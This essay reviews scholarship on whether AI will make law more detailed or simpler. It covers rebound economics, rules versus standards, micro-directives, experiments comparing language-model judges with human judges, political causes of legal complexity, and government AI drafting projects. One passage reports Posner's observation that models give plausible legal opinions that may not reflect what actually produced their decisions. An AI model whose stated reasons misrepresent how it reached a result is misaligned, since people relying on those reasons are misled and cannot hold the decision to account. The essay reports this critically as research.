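Cheap compliance may even reverse part of Chang's feedback loop. Firms that have paid to comply with a complicated regime often defend it because it keeps out competitors that have not. If AI lets newcomers comply for almost nothing, the regime no longer keeps them out, and established firms have less reason to defend it.

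Lawmakers who already have to estimate compliance costs would almost certainly notice if those costs fell. In the European Commission's formula, for example, the estimated cost of a reporting duty drops when officials enter fewer hours per task. An automatability trigger would go further by having a cabinet member announce the fall. But where lawmakers never gave compliance costs much thought, the costs did little to restrain them, so lowering the costs with AI would remove little restraint.

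### Does the coal comparison hold?

Chang's title refers to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased England's use of coal. Cheaper steam power made engines worth buying in industries that could not afford them before, and the new uses consumed more coal than the greater efficiency saved. Chang expects legal work to follow the same pattern.

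Efficiency does not always have this effect. If each task takes a tenth of the work it used to, total work rises only if people do more than ten times as many tasks. Economists use the term "rebound" for the share of the expected saving that is lost to extra use. A rebound of 30 percent means that people keep 70 percent of the saving, and only a rebound above 100 percent produces Jevons's paradox.

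The energy studies that Chang cites mostly find less than that. A 2016 review by Kenneth Gillingham, David Rapson and Gernot Wagner put the typical rebound at 20 to 40 percent, with another 20 to 30 percent in oil markets from effects on the wider economy. Most of the estimates surveyed in a 2007 report for the UK Energy Research Centre were above zero but below 100 percent. Chang has stronger examples from outside energy. Traffic on American urban interstates grows roughly in proportion to new road capacity, and word processors made legal documents longer and more detailed. These cases show that demand can absorb a saving completely, but not that it usually does.

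The prediction that law will become more intricate requires only a rebound above zero, while the prediction that lawyers will have more work requires one above 100 percent. The emissions register, for example, cost the factories €4.8 million a year before software cut the work to a tenth. The regulator could ask for more items that use up some of the €4.32 million saved, and the factories would then spend less than they originally did on a more intricate register.

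| Share of the saving spent on new items | Detail of the register | Industry's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unchanged | €0.48 million |
| 20% | 2.8 times as much | €1.34 million |
| 40% | 4.6 times as much | €2.21 million |
| 70% | 7.3 times as much | €3.50 million |
| 100% | 10 times as much | €4.80 million |
| 120% | 11.8 times as much | €5.66 million |

At a rebound of 40 percent, the factories spend less than half of what they used to, but the register is more than four times as detailed. Total compliance work can shrink even as the law becomes far too detailed for a person to follow unaided. A fall in firms' compliance spending would therefore not show that law was getting simpler.

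However, the energy percentages may be a poor guide to what lawmakers would do. Someone who buys coal pays for it and decides how much to use, whereas the factories pay for the register and the regulator decides how much detail to require. A regulator who never cared about the factories' costs might add nothing when those costs fall. One who had always wanted ten times the detail, and held back only because industry complained, might immediately add enough to use up the whole saving.

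### What the Clean Air Act can show

Chang's historical parallel is American air pollution law. Over several decades, pollution-control equipment improved and compliance got cheaper, while regulators tightened standards, covered more pollutants and made requirements more elaborate. The 1990 amendments ran to 328 pages and were far more complex than the original Clean Air Act of 1970. Chang says this happened "despite, or because of" technology that made compliance affordable, but the example cannot show whether cheaper compliance caused the changes.

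But the public may also have wanted cleaner air in 1990 than in 1970. If so, voters would have pressed for stricter and broader law even if the equipment had never improved. The 1990 amendments added programmes on acid rain, toxic air pollutants and ozone protection, and Congress had reasons to address each of these that were unrelated to the price of filters. Cheaper compliance and greater demand for clean air could each lead to a longer statute. Because both were changing while this one statute grew, its growth is consistent with either explanation.

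Strict law may also have come first and made compliance cheaper. Rozenshtein notes that regulators, led by California, have often set car emissions limits before the technology to meet them existed, and left manufacturers to develop it.

A better test would compare pollutants that worried the public equally but whose control costs fell at different speeds. If rules became more detailed faster where costs fell faster, that would support Chang's explanation. Chang does not make this comparison. Even if the result supported Chang, it would mostly concern the cost of cleaning up emissions, whereas AI mainly reduces paperwork. The history of tax software is a closer parallel because computers took over the paperwork itself.

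### Other ways to use cheap compliance

Lawmakers who notice that compliance has become cheap could apply existing duties to more people instead of adding detail. Frazier says that if compliance with AI transparency laws cost nothing or nearly nothing, there would be little reason not to regulate every developer. That could make the law simpler. SB 1047 needed its many thresholds partly to spare firms that could not afford to comply. A legislature that no longer worried about the cost to small firms could drop such exemptions, along with the work of finding out who qualifies.

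Lawmakers could also write less and leave more to the courts. Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, analyses a similar choice in private contracts. The buyer and seller of a used van can specify who will pay if the battery, the tyres or the windscreen wipers fail, or they can leave most of this out and go to court if they disagree. AI makes both options cheaper. Contracts will become more complete if the cost of filling gaps in them falls by a larger percentage than the cost of a dispute, and less complete if the reverse happens. Thompson thinks it is hard to predict which will happen. Lawmakers choosing between a rule and a standard face the same question.

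Abramowicz argues in *Law's Cost Disease* that law should change as legal work gets cheaper. Many doctrines depend on what lawyers and trials cost. Some will adjust on their own because judges already weigh expense when applying them, for instance when deciding whether a request for evidence is reasonable. With other doctrines, the role of cost is less explicit. Courts enforce the standard-form contracts that consumers sign without reading, partly because examining each one for fairness would cost too much. Judges seldom say so, which makes it harder for later judges to change course once the cost has fallen. Abramowicz urges courts to state openly when a doctrine depends on cost.

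This supports the idea that the price of legal work affects what lawmakers can sensibly require, but it casts doubt on the idea that the law will change on its own. Abramowicz also expects cheap legal work to push the law in a different direction from the one Chang describes. Cheaper litigation strengthens the case for standards, as in Kaplow's comparison, and Abramowicz would like lawmakers to use this to relax bright-line rules and build "a more nuanced legal system", in which judges would supply much of the detail.

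## The case that AI favours standards or ends the choice

McGinnis and Wasick (2015), like Abramowicz, expect standards to become more attractive. Their reason, given in *Law's Algorithm*, is that software will help people predict what a court will decide. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that machines will turn broad legislative goals into specific commands, so lawmakers will no longer have to choose between rules and standards.

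### A reasonable speed, predicted by software

In Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, McGinnis uses speed limits to explain how software could reduce the guesswork that makes standards burdensome. In the 1990s Montana replaced its numerical limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. Much litigation followed, and the Montana Supreme Court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice of their duties. McGinnis thinks cars could soon have an app that uses past decisions, the weather, the state of the road and the time of day to predict what speed would be legally reasonable. The driver would see a number, as on a road sign, but it would change with the conditions.

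In Kaplow's inequality, the app lowers the cost of advice under a standard towards its cost under a rule. Courts could still adapt the standard to facts that no legislator foresaw, but drivers would face less uncertainty. McGinnis describes a limiting case in which legal search is free and always gives the right answer, so that law can be flexible and still known in advance. The argument also holds for imperfect search. Other things being equal, better prediction helps standards more than rules, because rules are already easier to predict.

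Court decisions may give such an app little information. A judge who finds that 60 mph was unreasonable one foggy night has not decided whether 50 would have been. Thousands of decisions might narrow the range on a busy road, but few roads have that many. And if drivers trust the app, fewer will end up in court, so the app will have fewer new decisions to learn from. The speed it gives could then stay the same for years only because nobody challenges it.

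The prediction is also not binding, so a driver who keeps to the app's 58 mph could still lose in court if the judge disagrees. The state could promise not to punish anyone who follows the app, which would give drivers the notice that the Montana court wanted. But the app's number would then work as a speed limit, and drivers would in practice follow a rule set by software, even though the statute contained a standard.

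### When the past is a poor guide

Fagan and Levmore (2019) argue in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion* that machine learning is much less impressive when the future differs from the past. If new factors keep appearing, a rule fitted to old data goes wrong, and a looser standard that lets a judge respond to those factors can do better. Many people expect AI to favour rules instead, because machine learning finds patterns in large data sets and so should let lawmakers write finely tuned rules with fewer mistakes.

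They apply this to bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. They also warn about reversal paradoxes, in which the totals show the opposite pattern from every group within them. Suppose, in an invented example, that a county wants a rule on whether to supervise the defendants it releases. Its records show how many of them missed their court dates:

| | Supervised | Not supervised |
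|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| High-risk defendants | 270 of 900 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All defendants | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

Within each risk group, supervised defendants missed court less often than the others. Overall, they missed court about twice as often, because judges had mostly chosen high-risk defendants for supervision. A program without data on risk could not detect this and would wrongly recommend a rule ending supervision, while a judge who knew the defendants might avoid the mistake.

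Fagan and Levmore point out that huge data sets are rare in law, so lawmakers should not expect AI to outperform people there. They want people to overrule AI where measurement is difficult, much as judges now overrule outdated precedents. They expect rules to prevail where measurement is easy and prediction is accurate.

The seeming contradiction with McGinnis and Wasick, who think that accurate prediction favours standards, comes from a difference in what is being predicted. Fagan and Levmore mostly discuss predicting events, such as whether a defendant will come back to court, which helps lawmakers write a good rule, whereas McGinnis and Wasick discuss predicting court decisions, which helps citizens cope with a standard. On a road with good crash data and consistent judges, AI would make both a rule and a standard work better.

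Software will also be worse at predicting court decisions if the future differs from the past. An app trained on old judgments would be little help when self-driving lorries first share a road with cyclists. Lawmakers might still prefer a standard for that road, as Fagan and Levmore recommend, but drivers would have to guess what it required.

### From a legislative goal to a dashboard

In Casey and Niblett's account, lawmakers would enact general legal goals, and machines would translate them into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". When someone faced a legal choice, a machine would select the command that fitted their situation and send it to them. Casey and Niblett call these commands "micro-directives".

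Suppose a legislature tells its road agency to keep the combined cost of delay and crashes as low as possible, and values an hour of a driver's time at $30. The agency trains a system on crash records to estimate the expected cost of crashes at different speeds. When a car enters a certain ten-mile stretch of road, its sensors report the visibility, and the system adds up the costs of each speed (all figures are invented):

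| Speed | Cost of time | Crash cost, clear | Total, clear | Crash cost, fog | Total, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | $7.50 | $0.60 | $8.10 | $2.00 | $9.50 |
| 50 mph | $6.00 | $0.90 | $6.90 | $4.50 | $10.50 |
| 60 mph | $5.00 | $1.50 | $6.50 | $9.00 | $14.00 |

The dashboard shows 60 mph on a clear day and 40 mph in fog, because each speed has the lowest total in those conditions. The road's limit changes without a legislative vote or court ruling.

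The driver has less to work out than under California's law, which combines numerical limits with a duty to drive prudently. But a realistic system would account for much more than fog. Suppose it used ten factors, such as traffic, road surface, tyre wear and the driver's experience, and sorted each into five levels. It would then need a command for each of 9,765,625 (5^10) combinations on this one stretch of road. Nobody would have to write them all out, because the system could compute each one when a car needed it.

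People who expect more rules and people who expect more standards can both cite the micro-directive as support. It resembles a rule because the driver gets a fixed number before acting, but it also resembles a standard because the legislature enacted only a broad goal, and what that goal requires depends on the circumstances.

The command is simple, but the law behind it is extremely intricate. A driver needs only one number to know what to do now. To work out what the law will require tomorrow, or whether 40 was the right number today, the driver needs all ten factors and the agency's crash estimates.

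Micro-directives would not spare legislators the hardest part of drafting, either. Legislators would have to decide openly how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury, or leave that decision to whoever builds the system. If they disagreed, they could not settle on a word like "unreasonable", because the system cannot work without numbers. If the legislature valued an hour at $60 instead of $30, the totals in fog would become $17.00, $16.50 and $19.00, and the dashboard would show 50 instead of 40.

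Because the driver's experience is one of the ten factors, two drivers in the same fog could be given different speed limits. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat have developed this idea as "personalised law", in which legal duties vary with the person as well as the situation. Casey and Niblett see an early form of this in personalised default rules, terms the law supplies when people have not chosen their own. Personalisation would make the catalogue even larger, and drivers could no longer learn their limit by watching the cars around them.

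*A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (Pasquale 2019) objects to this kind of automation, arguing that legal decisions are legitimate only if a responsible person gives reasons for them in language. Its example is a red-light camera whose fines come straight out of motorists' bank accounts, with no appeal. No official's bias affects the fine, but responsibility for it has moved from officials to programmers. Pasquale does accept some automation, such as a chatbot that handles fishing licences.

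Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) makes a related objection to AI judges in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. Even if a system accurately predicted how a good judge would decide a case, it would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Courts may usually rule against drivers in a certain position, but that does not explain why a particular driver ought to lose.

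This matters less for McGinnis and Wasick's app as long as a judge still hears disputed cases and explains the result, but much more if the prediction replaces the hearing. The general reason for a micro-directive is the legislature's goal of avoiding crashes and delay. A driver who wanted to challenge a fine would still need somebody to explain why the system treated her tyres and the fog as it did.

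### Cheaper contracts and cheaper lawsuits

Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, models how the buyer and seller of the used van decide how detailed to make their contract. They deal with the most likely and most important problems first, so each further clause saves them less than the one before. It also costs more, because the remaining problems are harder to foresee. They stop when the next clause would cost as much as it saves.

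AI makes each contract clause cheaper, but it also makes lawsuits cheaper, so each clause saves less. If the two effects are about equal, the outcome depends on how quickly the savings fall and the costs rise with each added clause. Almost any delay to a major construction project is expensive, so even the hundredth clause may save a lot, and Thompson expects these contracts to become more complete. For mass-market consumer goods, Thompson expects less complete contracts and more litigation.

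Cheaper lawsuits also make disputes harder to settle once they have started. Suppose the van breaks down and $6,000 is at stake. The buyer thinks they have a 70 percent chance of winning, the seller thinks the chance is 50 percent, and a trial would cost each of them $1,000. The buyer will accept anything above $4,200 − $1,000, or $3,200. The seller will pay up to $3,000 + $1,000, or $4,000, so they can settle. If AI halves the cost of a trial, the buyer wants at least $3,700 and the seller will pay no more than $3,500, so they go to court.

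The example assumes that AI does not change the parties' estimates. If both used software that predicted the court's decision, as McGinnis and Wasick imagine, they might agree on 60 percent. The buyer would then accept as little as $3,100 and the seller would pay up to $4,100, so they could again settle.

Statutes differ from contracts in ways that limit the comparison. The buyer and seller pay for both the contract and any lawsuit, so they have good reason to weigh one cost against the other. The legislature pays for much of the drafting of a statute, but firms and courts bear many of the later costs. A van contract covers a single sale, whereas thousands of people may rely on one statute, which strengthens the case for working out its content in advance. And a court filling a gap in a contract tries to infer what those two parties would have wanted, while a high court interpreting a statute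 often settles the question for everyone.

Thompson's forecast for tort law, which covers accidents and other wrongs, applies more easily to standards. Strangers whose cars collide usually have no contract that AI could make more complete, so only the fall in litigation costs matters. Thompson expects more tort cases to reach trial, which would give courts more chances to revise precedents. Precedents on the duty to take reasonable care could then accumulate much faster. As they turned parts of the standard into rules, the law of accidents could become more intricate without any new legislation. However, Thompson adds that overwhelmed courts might discourage lawsuits by raising filing fees.

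### How language models apply standards

To predict or replace judgements under a standard, machines have to apply standards roughly as people do. Researchers have begun to test this by giving language models the same questions they gave to judges and members of the public.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. A trial court had convicted a military chief of aiding an army's crimes, and the issue was whether the law required proof that he had specifically directed his support towards those crimes. The precedent supplied with the case required such proof in some versions but not in others. The defendant was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and had ridiculed the tribunal.

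The judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, and on average they gave the precedent little weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, as law students had done in a separate experiment. Legal scholars call this approach "formalism". Posner and Saran tried prompts meant to make the model decide more like a judge, without success.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) then used a case that sets a rule against a standard. In one version, two friends who live in Nebraska have a car accident in Kansas. The passenger suffers $750,000 of harm, such as pain and scarring, and sues the driver. Kansas caps damages of this kind at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the court has to decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court follows a rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court follows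 a standard and applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The original experiment treated Nebraska, where both friends lived, as that state.

Sixty-one federal judges gave the designers' answer only 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs (25 for each of eight versions of the case), so it did equally well under the rule and the standard. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 percent and did better under the rule than under the standard. GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it always chose the law of the friends' home state, even when the Wyoming rule pointed to the other state.

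Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, so GPT-5's perfect score may not show that AI can apply a standard without error. Judges applying the standard must consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live, and where any relationship between them is centred. The materials also allowed several reasons for departing from the law of the home state. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there. If that was a legitimate use of discretion, some of the judges' "errors" were not errors, and GPT-5 was treating a standard as a rule.

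The judges may also have thought the cap unjust. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, although the designers' answers called for 46 percent, and the shortfall was larger under the standard than under the rule. This would fit the usual view that standards leave judges more room to do what they think is fair. The evidence is not firm, because there were only 61 judges and the rule and the standard pointed to different states.

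Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, found other signs that models treat standards as rules. They asked 26 models and about 250 people to name a reasonable amount in 25 situations, such as how late a building project may run. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied much less. Most models answered 24 hours almost every time they were asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. At least half of the models' answers on the price of a permit to demonstrate in a city park were exactly $50, while people's answers varied widely.

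The models also favoured governments and employers more than people did. The median model answer allowed the government to detain an immigrant for 90 days before deportation, compared with 10 days for the median person. It allowed an employer to stop former staff from working for competitors for 12 months, compared with 6 months for the median person. The questions contained few facts, and Patel and colleagues told the models not to show reasoning, so a detailed case might produce more varied answers.

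Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases in which following a rule conflicts with doing justice. Their six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced law against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to predict a judge's decision, instead of making their own, reduced their formalism somewhat, but they remained far more rigid than people. This is a problem for McGinnis and Wasick's app, which has to predict how judges use their discretion.

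*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' criminal sentences with the average sentence that judges gave, and every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but treats the result as a sign that models can be more accurate than judges. However, sentences can be consistent without being accurate. A program that always gave the average would get a perfect score on this test, even if the judges had good reasons to differ or the average was too harsh.

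A model can also give consistent answers that differ from those of other models. An article from Vanderbilt Law School describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 recommendations about whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other side could get full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. A government that used AI to apply a standard could therefore change what the standard required by changing its AI supplier.

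The models' written opinions also may not explain their decisions. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner noted that models give plausible legal arguments, but that these may not be what produced the result. A model could then appear to satisfy Pasquale's demand for reasons without doing so.

*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) predicts that AI courts would also change what people value in a legal system. In criminal cases and appeals, people often care most that judges use discretion and moral judgement, which the article calls "equitable justice". Because AI courts would be efficient and at least appear impartial, they would encourage a shift towards "codified justice", which favours standardisation over discretion. As more people came to value standardisation, AI courts would become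 easier to accept.

The experiments cannot show whether public values would change in this way, but they suggest that AI could make decisions uniform even if lawmakers kept writing standards. A housing law might require "reasonable notice" before a landlord enters, and an AI court might read that as 24 hours in every case, whether the landlord wanted to stop a leak or repaint a bedroom.

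## The case that politics decides, and how governments use AI on their own rules

In Kaplow's models, a lawmaker adds detail when the better conduct it produces is worth the cost, and in Chang's account, lawmakers add it when firms can afford to comply. Several political scientists and economists describe legislators who consider neither. They add an exception because a colleague wants it in return for a vote, or require an extra approval because they distrust the president who will carry out the law. If most detail gets into law this way, cheap compliance should have little effect on how detailed laws are, though cheap drafting could have more. Governments have already begun to use AI to write, review and repeal their own rules.

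### Detail as the price of a vote

The legal scholar Peter Schuck set out an early version of this view in *Legal Complexity* (*Duke Law Journal*, October 1992). He argued that legislators, officials, lawyers and others who make law complicated often gain from doing so and bear few of the costs. According to *Fragmented Political Structures and Fragmented Law*, Schuck thought that growing complexity made law harder to predict and more cumbersome and expensive to administer.

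Teles (2012), in *Kludgeocracy*, explains how this complexity arises in the United States. "Kludge" is programmers' slang for a clumsy patch that keeps an old system working. A bill in Congress needs the agreement of both chambers and the president, and most bills must first pass through subcommittees and committees. The 2010 health reform went through five committees. In the Senate, opponents can also block a bill unless a supermajority votes to end debate.

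Teles argues that each of the many chances to block a bill in Congress works like a toll booth, where somebody lets the bill through in exchange for a concession. The concession is often a promise to leave a favoured programme alone, so Congress puts the new programme on top of the old one instead of replacing it. Diver expected large legislatures to settle their differences with vague words like "unreasonable", but they can also do it by adding clauses that give each side part of what it wants.

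Federal school funding shows that the burden of compliance may have little influence on lawmakers. In the mid-twentieth century, conservatives could not stop Congress from funding schools, but they got the money divided among many small programmes, which they expected to grow less than a simple grant to poor districts. Instead, each programme gained supporters who fought to keep it. By the time Teles wrote, school leaders faced dozens of overlapping programmes and concentrated on staying within the rules, which made them reluctant to try new ways of running schools. This burden did not persuade Congress to merge the programmes.

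Complicated law can also hide who benefits from it. Teles says that businesses prefer a tax break or an obscure regulatory advantage to an open handout, because the public finds these harder to object to. Wilson Quarterly's *A Rube Goldberg Government*, a summary of a 2013 version of the essay, adds that lobbyists, consultants and contractors make a living by navigating the system and often recommend more of the same. AI could weaken the motive for concealment if journalists can ask a model which firms qualify for an obscure exemption.

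Sometimes a government wants its rules to be burdensome. The public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan argue in their 2018 book *Administrative Burden* that politicians use paperwork to achieve what they would struggle to enact openly. A government that wants fewer people to claim a benefit can keep the benefit but require more documents and more frequent renewals. The burden on claimants includes the time spent finding out about the programme, the work of proving they qualify, and the stress or stigma of applying.

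Compliance cost matters a great deal to such a government, but in the opposite way from the one Chang describes. If AI filled in the forms for free, they would no longer deter anyone. The government would then have a reason to add more forms, or to require something AI could not supply, such as an in-person interview.

### Passing laws to look competent

Other laws may exist mainly to impress voters. Gratton, Guiso and colleagues (2021), in *From Weber to Kafka*, assume that passing a reform makes a politician look competent until voters learn that it does not work, which happens only after the bureaucracy has implemented it. A politician with nothing useful to offer may therefore pass a useless reform and hope that her term ends before voters find out.

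In the model, each politician has one reform, which she can pass or drop. A competent politician passes hers only if it is good. An incompetent politician's reform is always bad, and she has to decide whether to risk passing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all politicians are competent, that a competent politician has a good reform 60 percent of the time, and that the bureaucracy carries out half of all reforms before the term ends.

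The model then predicts that incompetent politicians will pass their useless reforms about 26 percent of the time. At that rate, voters put the chance that a politician is competent at 70 percent if her reform has yet to take effect, zero if it has failed, and 35 percent if she passed nothing. An incompetent politician who passes a useless reform is equally likely to end up at 70 percent or at zero. That averages 35 percent, the same as if she had passed nothing, so some incompetent politicians pass their reforms and others do not.

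The result changes with the speed of the bureaucracy:

| Reforms carried out before the term ends | Incompetent politicians who pass a useless reform |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 20% | 49% |

A shorter term gives the bureaucracy less time to carry out laws, so voters discover fewer failures. A backlog has the same effect, and each useless law adds to it, which slows the bureaucracy further and makes the next useless law safer to pass. Gratton and colleagues conclude that even a brief period of political instability can leave a country stuck with too many laws and a bureaucracy that cannot carry them out.

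This calculation includes neither the cost of complying nor the cost of drafting. AI could still affect the outcome by helping officials carry out reforms faster. Useless reforms would then fail while the politicians who passed them were still in office, so politicians would have less reason to pass them.

Gratton and colleagues tested the model on Italy, where the end of the Cold War broke up a party system in which the Christian Democrats had led every governing coalition since 1948. Coalitions then changed more often, new parties appeared and disappeared, and elections became more frequent. They analysed more than 75,000 laws from 1948 to 2016, containing about 100 million words. After the party system broke up, parliament produced twice as many words of law each quarter. Drafting also got worse on several measures, including the length and phrasing of sentences and the density of cross-references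 to other laws, which are part of what makes law intricate.

Germany had no similar jump in legislation, although the Cold War ended there too and it also signed the Maastricht Treaty, which set up the European Union. Neither event is therefore likely to have directly caused Italy's jump, but much else changed in Italy in those years.

A comparison of individual politicians in seven Italian parliaments is better evidence of the motive. Three of the parliaments ended within two years instead of lasting the full five. In those short parliaments, less competent members introduced 18 percent more bills each and passed 30 percent more laws. They were also 8 to 9 percentage points more likely than average to win re-election. The researchers judged competence by members' earnings in the labour market, a rough measure because a talented schoolteacher may earn less than a mediocre lawyer. Claudio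 Michelacci, one of the four researchers, told the American Economic Association that politicians now "pass more laws just to give the impression that they are fixing problems".

### What was 65 percent more complex

Legislators may also write detailed laws because they distrust whoever will carry them out. This is most likely under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress. *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* (Farhang, 2021) describes research linking divided government to strategic choices about the content of laws and the arrangements for carrying them out.

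In *Power in Text*, Shaffer (2020) measured those arrangements in nearly all the federal laws Congress enacted from 1993 to 2014, leaving out budget laws and trivial ones such as those naming monuments. A neural network picked out the government bodies and officials each law named, and Shaffer counted a link between two of them whenever the same section mentioned both. Under Congress's drafting rules, a section should contain, as nearly as possible, a single proposition, so bodies named in the same section probably share a decision. A law's complexity score is the average number of links per body.

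Suppose a foreign aid law has three sections. The first names the State and Defense Departments, the second names both departments and a Senate committee, and the third names only the State Department. Each department has three links and the committee has two, so the law scores 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7.

Shaffer treated a law as important if the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress, mentioned it in its year-end summary. About 18 percent of the laws qualified. Important laws scored about 65 percent higher under divided government than under unified government. The gap was still over 50 percent after Shaffer allowed for other differences, such as the policy area and the sponsor's ideology. Shaffer found no detectable gap among the remaining laws.

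These results suggest that legislators divide power among more bodies when they distrust the president. They are weaker evidence that legislators make the law more intricate for the people who must obey it, because Shaffer did not count conditions, exceptions or calculations. A short statute that made five agencies consult one another would score far higher than one with forty pages of exemptions all administered by one agency, which would score zero.

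Shaffer cites more direct evidence from the political scientist Rachel VanSickle-Ward, who found in 2014 that lawmakers wrote more specific laws under divided government. That difference also disappeared for less important issues.

Shaffer argues that the gap is missing in everyday laws because elaborate arrangements take a lot of work to design. Legislators have to research existing law, consult interest groups and agency heads, and devise procedures that will push officials towards the decisions legislators want. They do this only when the issue matters to their constituents. So political conflict may give legislators a reason to write detailed laws, but the work involved still limits how often they do it. If AI did most of the research and drafting, they might start to constrain the president in everyday laws too.

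### AI as a supplier of detail

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make a similar argument in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025). They think American legislators already want more detail than their staff can write, and AI will supply it. The 65 percent figure is part of their evidence, and they expect the conditions behind it to persist. By their count, 27 Congresses had unified government and seven had divided government between 1900 and 1970. Since then, 20 have been divided and eight unified, including the one that began in January 2025.

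Schneier and Sanders give other reasons for the demand. Congress passes so few laws that legislators and lobbyists try to put everything into each major bill. In June 2024 the Supreme Court also overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, which had given agencies broad power to fill in what statutes left open. Congress now has to specify more itself or delegate the decision explicitly. But delegation may take only a sentence, so the ruling does not force Congress to write long statutes. They also acknowledge that legislators often prefer vague laws, which leave the unpopular decisions to somebody else.

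On the supply side, Schneier and Sanders point to research that found that the American state legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. A part-time legislator with little staff may have no other source of text. They think an AI tool could do as much work for such an office as several extra employees, at far lower cost. It could write about farm machinery as easily as about street lighting and keep track of how a bill interacts with thousands of pages of existing law. It could also catch drafting errors. In 2015 a four-word mistake nearly brought down the 2010 health reform, which would have endangered coverage for more than seven million people.

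*AI-Generated Law* (2025), a later essay on Schneier's blog, acknowledges that drafting rarely holds up new legislation, because negotiating and amending a bill takes much longer. It therefore predicts that AI will make laws more elaborate rather than faster to pass, since AI could outline provisions for "dozens, even thousands, of special cases". Some of these provisions could be what the political scientist Amy McKay calls microlegislation, loopholes that readers may not notice until they take effect.

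A reader who signed as Felix objected in the comments that AI would not make the law more sophisticated. Felix argued that if AI applies a general principle correctly to a thousand cases, the law could simply state the principle, and if AI applies it badly, the law contains a thousand mistakes.

This objection is good where a legislator has one clear aim, such as reducing the combined harm from crashes and delay, but weaker for the bargains that Teles describes. Nobody could deduce an exemption for one district's shipyard from the purpose of a shipping law, so someone has to write it out. AI makes such exemptions faster to draft. A party leader whose staff can produce a workable one in an hour could offer a different exemption to every wavering member, and the bill might pass sooner as well as grow longer.

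Legislators would still have to agree to all these exemptions, and each one adds something to object to. Neither essay compares a legislature's laws from before and after it adopted AI, so AI's effect on how detailed laws are remains a prediction.

### From announcement to enactment

Governments have announced far more AI lawmaking than they have enacted. Some of the best-known projects are for writing law and others are for cutting it:

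| Government | Date | Task for AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | From 2020 | Help revise the state's administrative code | 2.2 million words removed, according to a former lieutenant governor |
| Porto Alegre, Brazil | 2023 | Write an ordinance on replacing water meters | Passed unanimously |
| United Arab Emirates | April 2025 | Suggest updates to laws and speed up legislation by up to 70% | A plan when announced |
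| US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) | July 2025 | Help eliminate half of all federal regulations | A proposal when reported |
| US Department of Transportation | December 2025 | Draft proposed regulations | One aviation rule drafted but not published by January 2026 |

The Porto Alegre ordinance on water meters is the first enacted law known to have been written by AI. Ramiro Rosário, a council member, asked ChatGPT for help with a local problem and did not tell his colleagues before they voted. This one ordinance shows that a council will pass AI-written text, but not whether AI makes law more detailed.

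The Emirati plan is much larger. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would connect AI to the courts, public administration and global policy trends, and the system would regularly propose changes to federal and local law. The government has promised to spend more than $3 billion to become "AI-native" by 2027. *AI-Generated Law* argues that speed is unlikely to be the main benefit, since even a small group of ruling families has to bargain over what a law should contain. A system that keeps proposing updates could make law either simpler or more intricate, depending on what its operators ask it to look for.

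The US Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with AI is the best documented. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica described it from official records and interviews with six staff members. The department had shown more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. According to one attendee, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the legal text that would go into the federal code. Several employees said the presenter was not very worried about errors, because staff would check the drafts.

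Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce the first version. According to notes of a meeting, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Some of the AI's output would replace their work, so faster drafting would not necessarily increase the total number of rules.

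Ohio has gone furthest in using AI to cut regulation. Jon Husted, who was lieutenant governor during the state's review and later became a US senator, says it removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. But he promotes the method and has proposed using it on federal law, and his figure does not separate what the AI contributed from what officials would have found without it. An AI system can flag two duplicate paragraphs in seconds, but someone with legal authority still has to repeal one of them.

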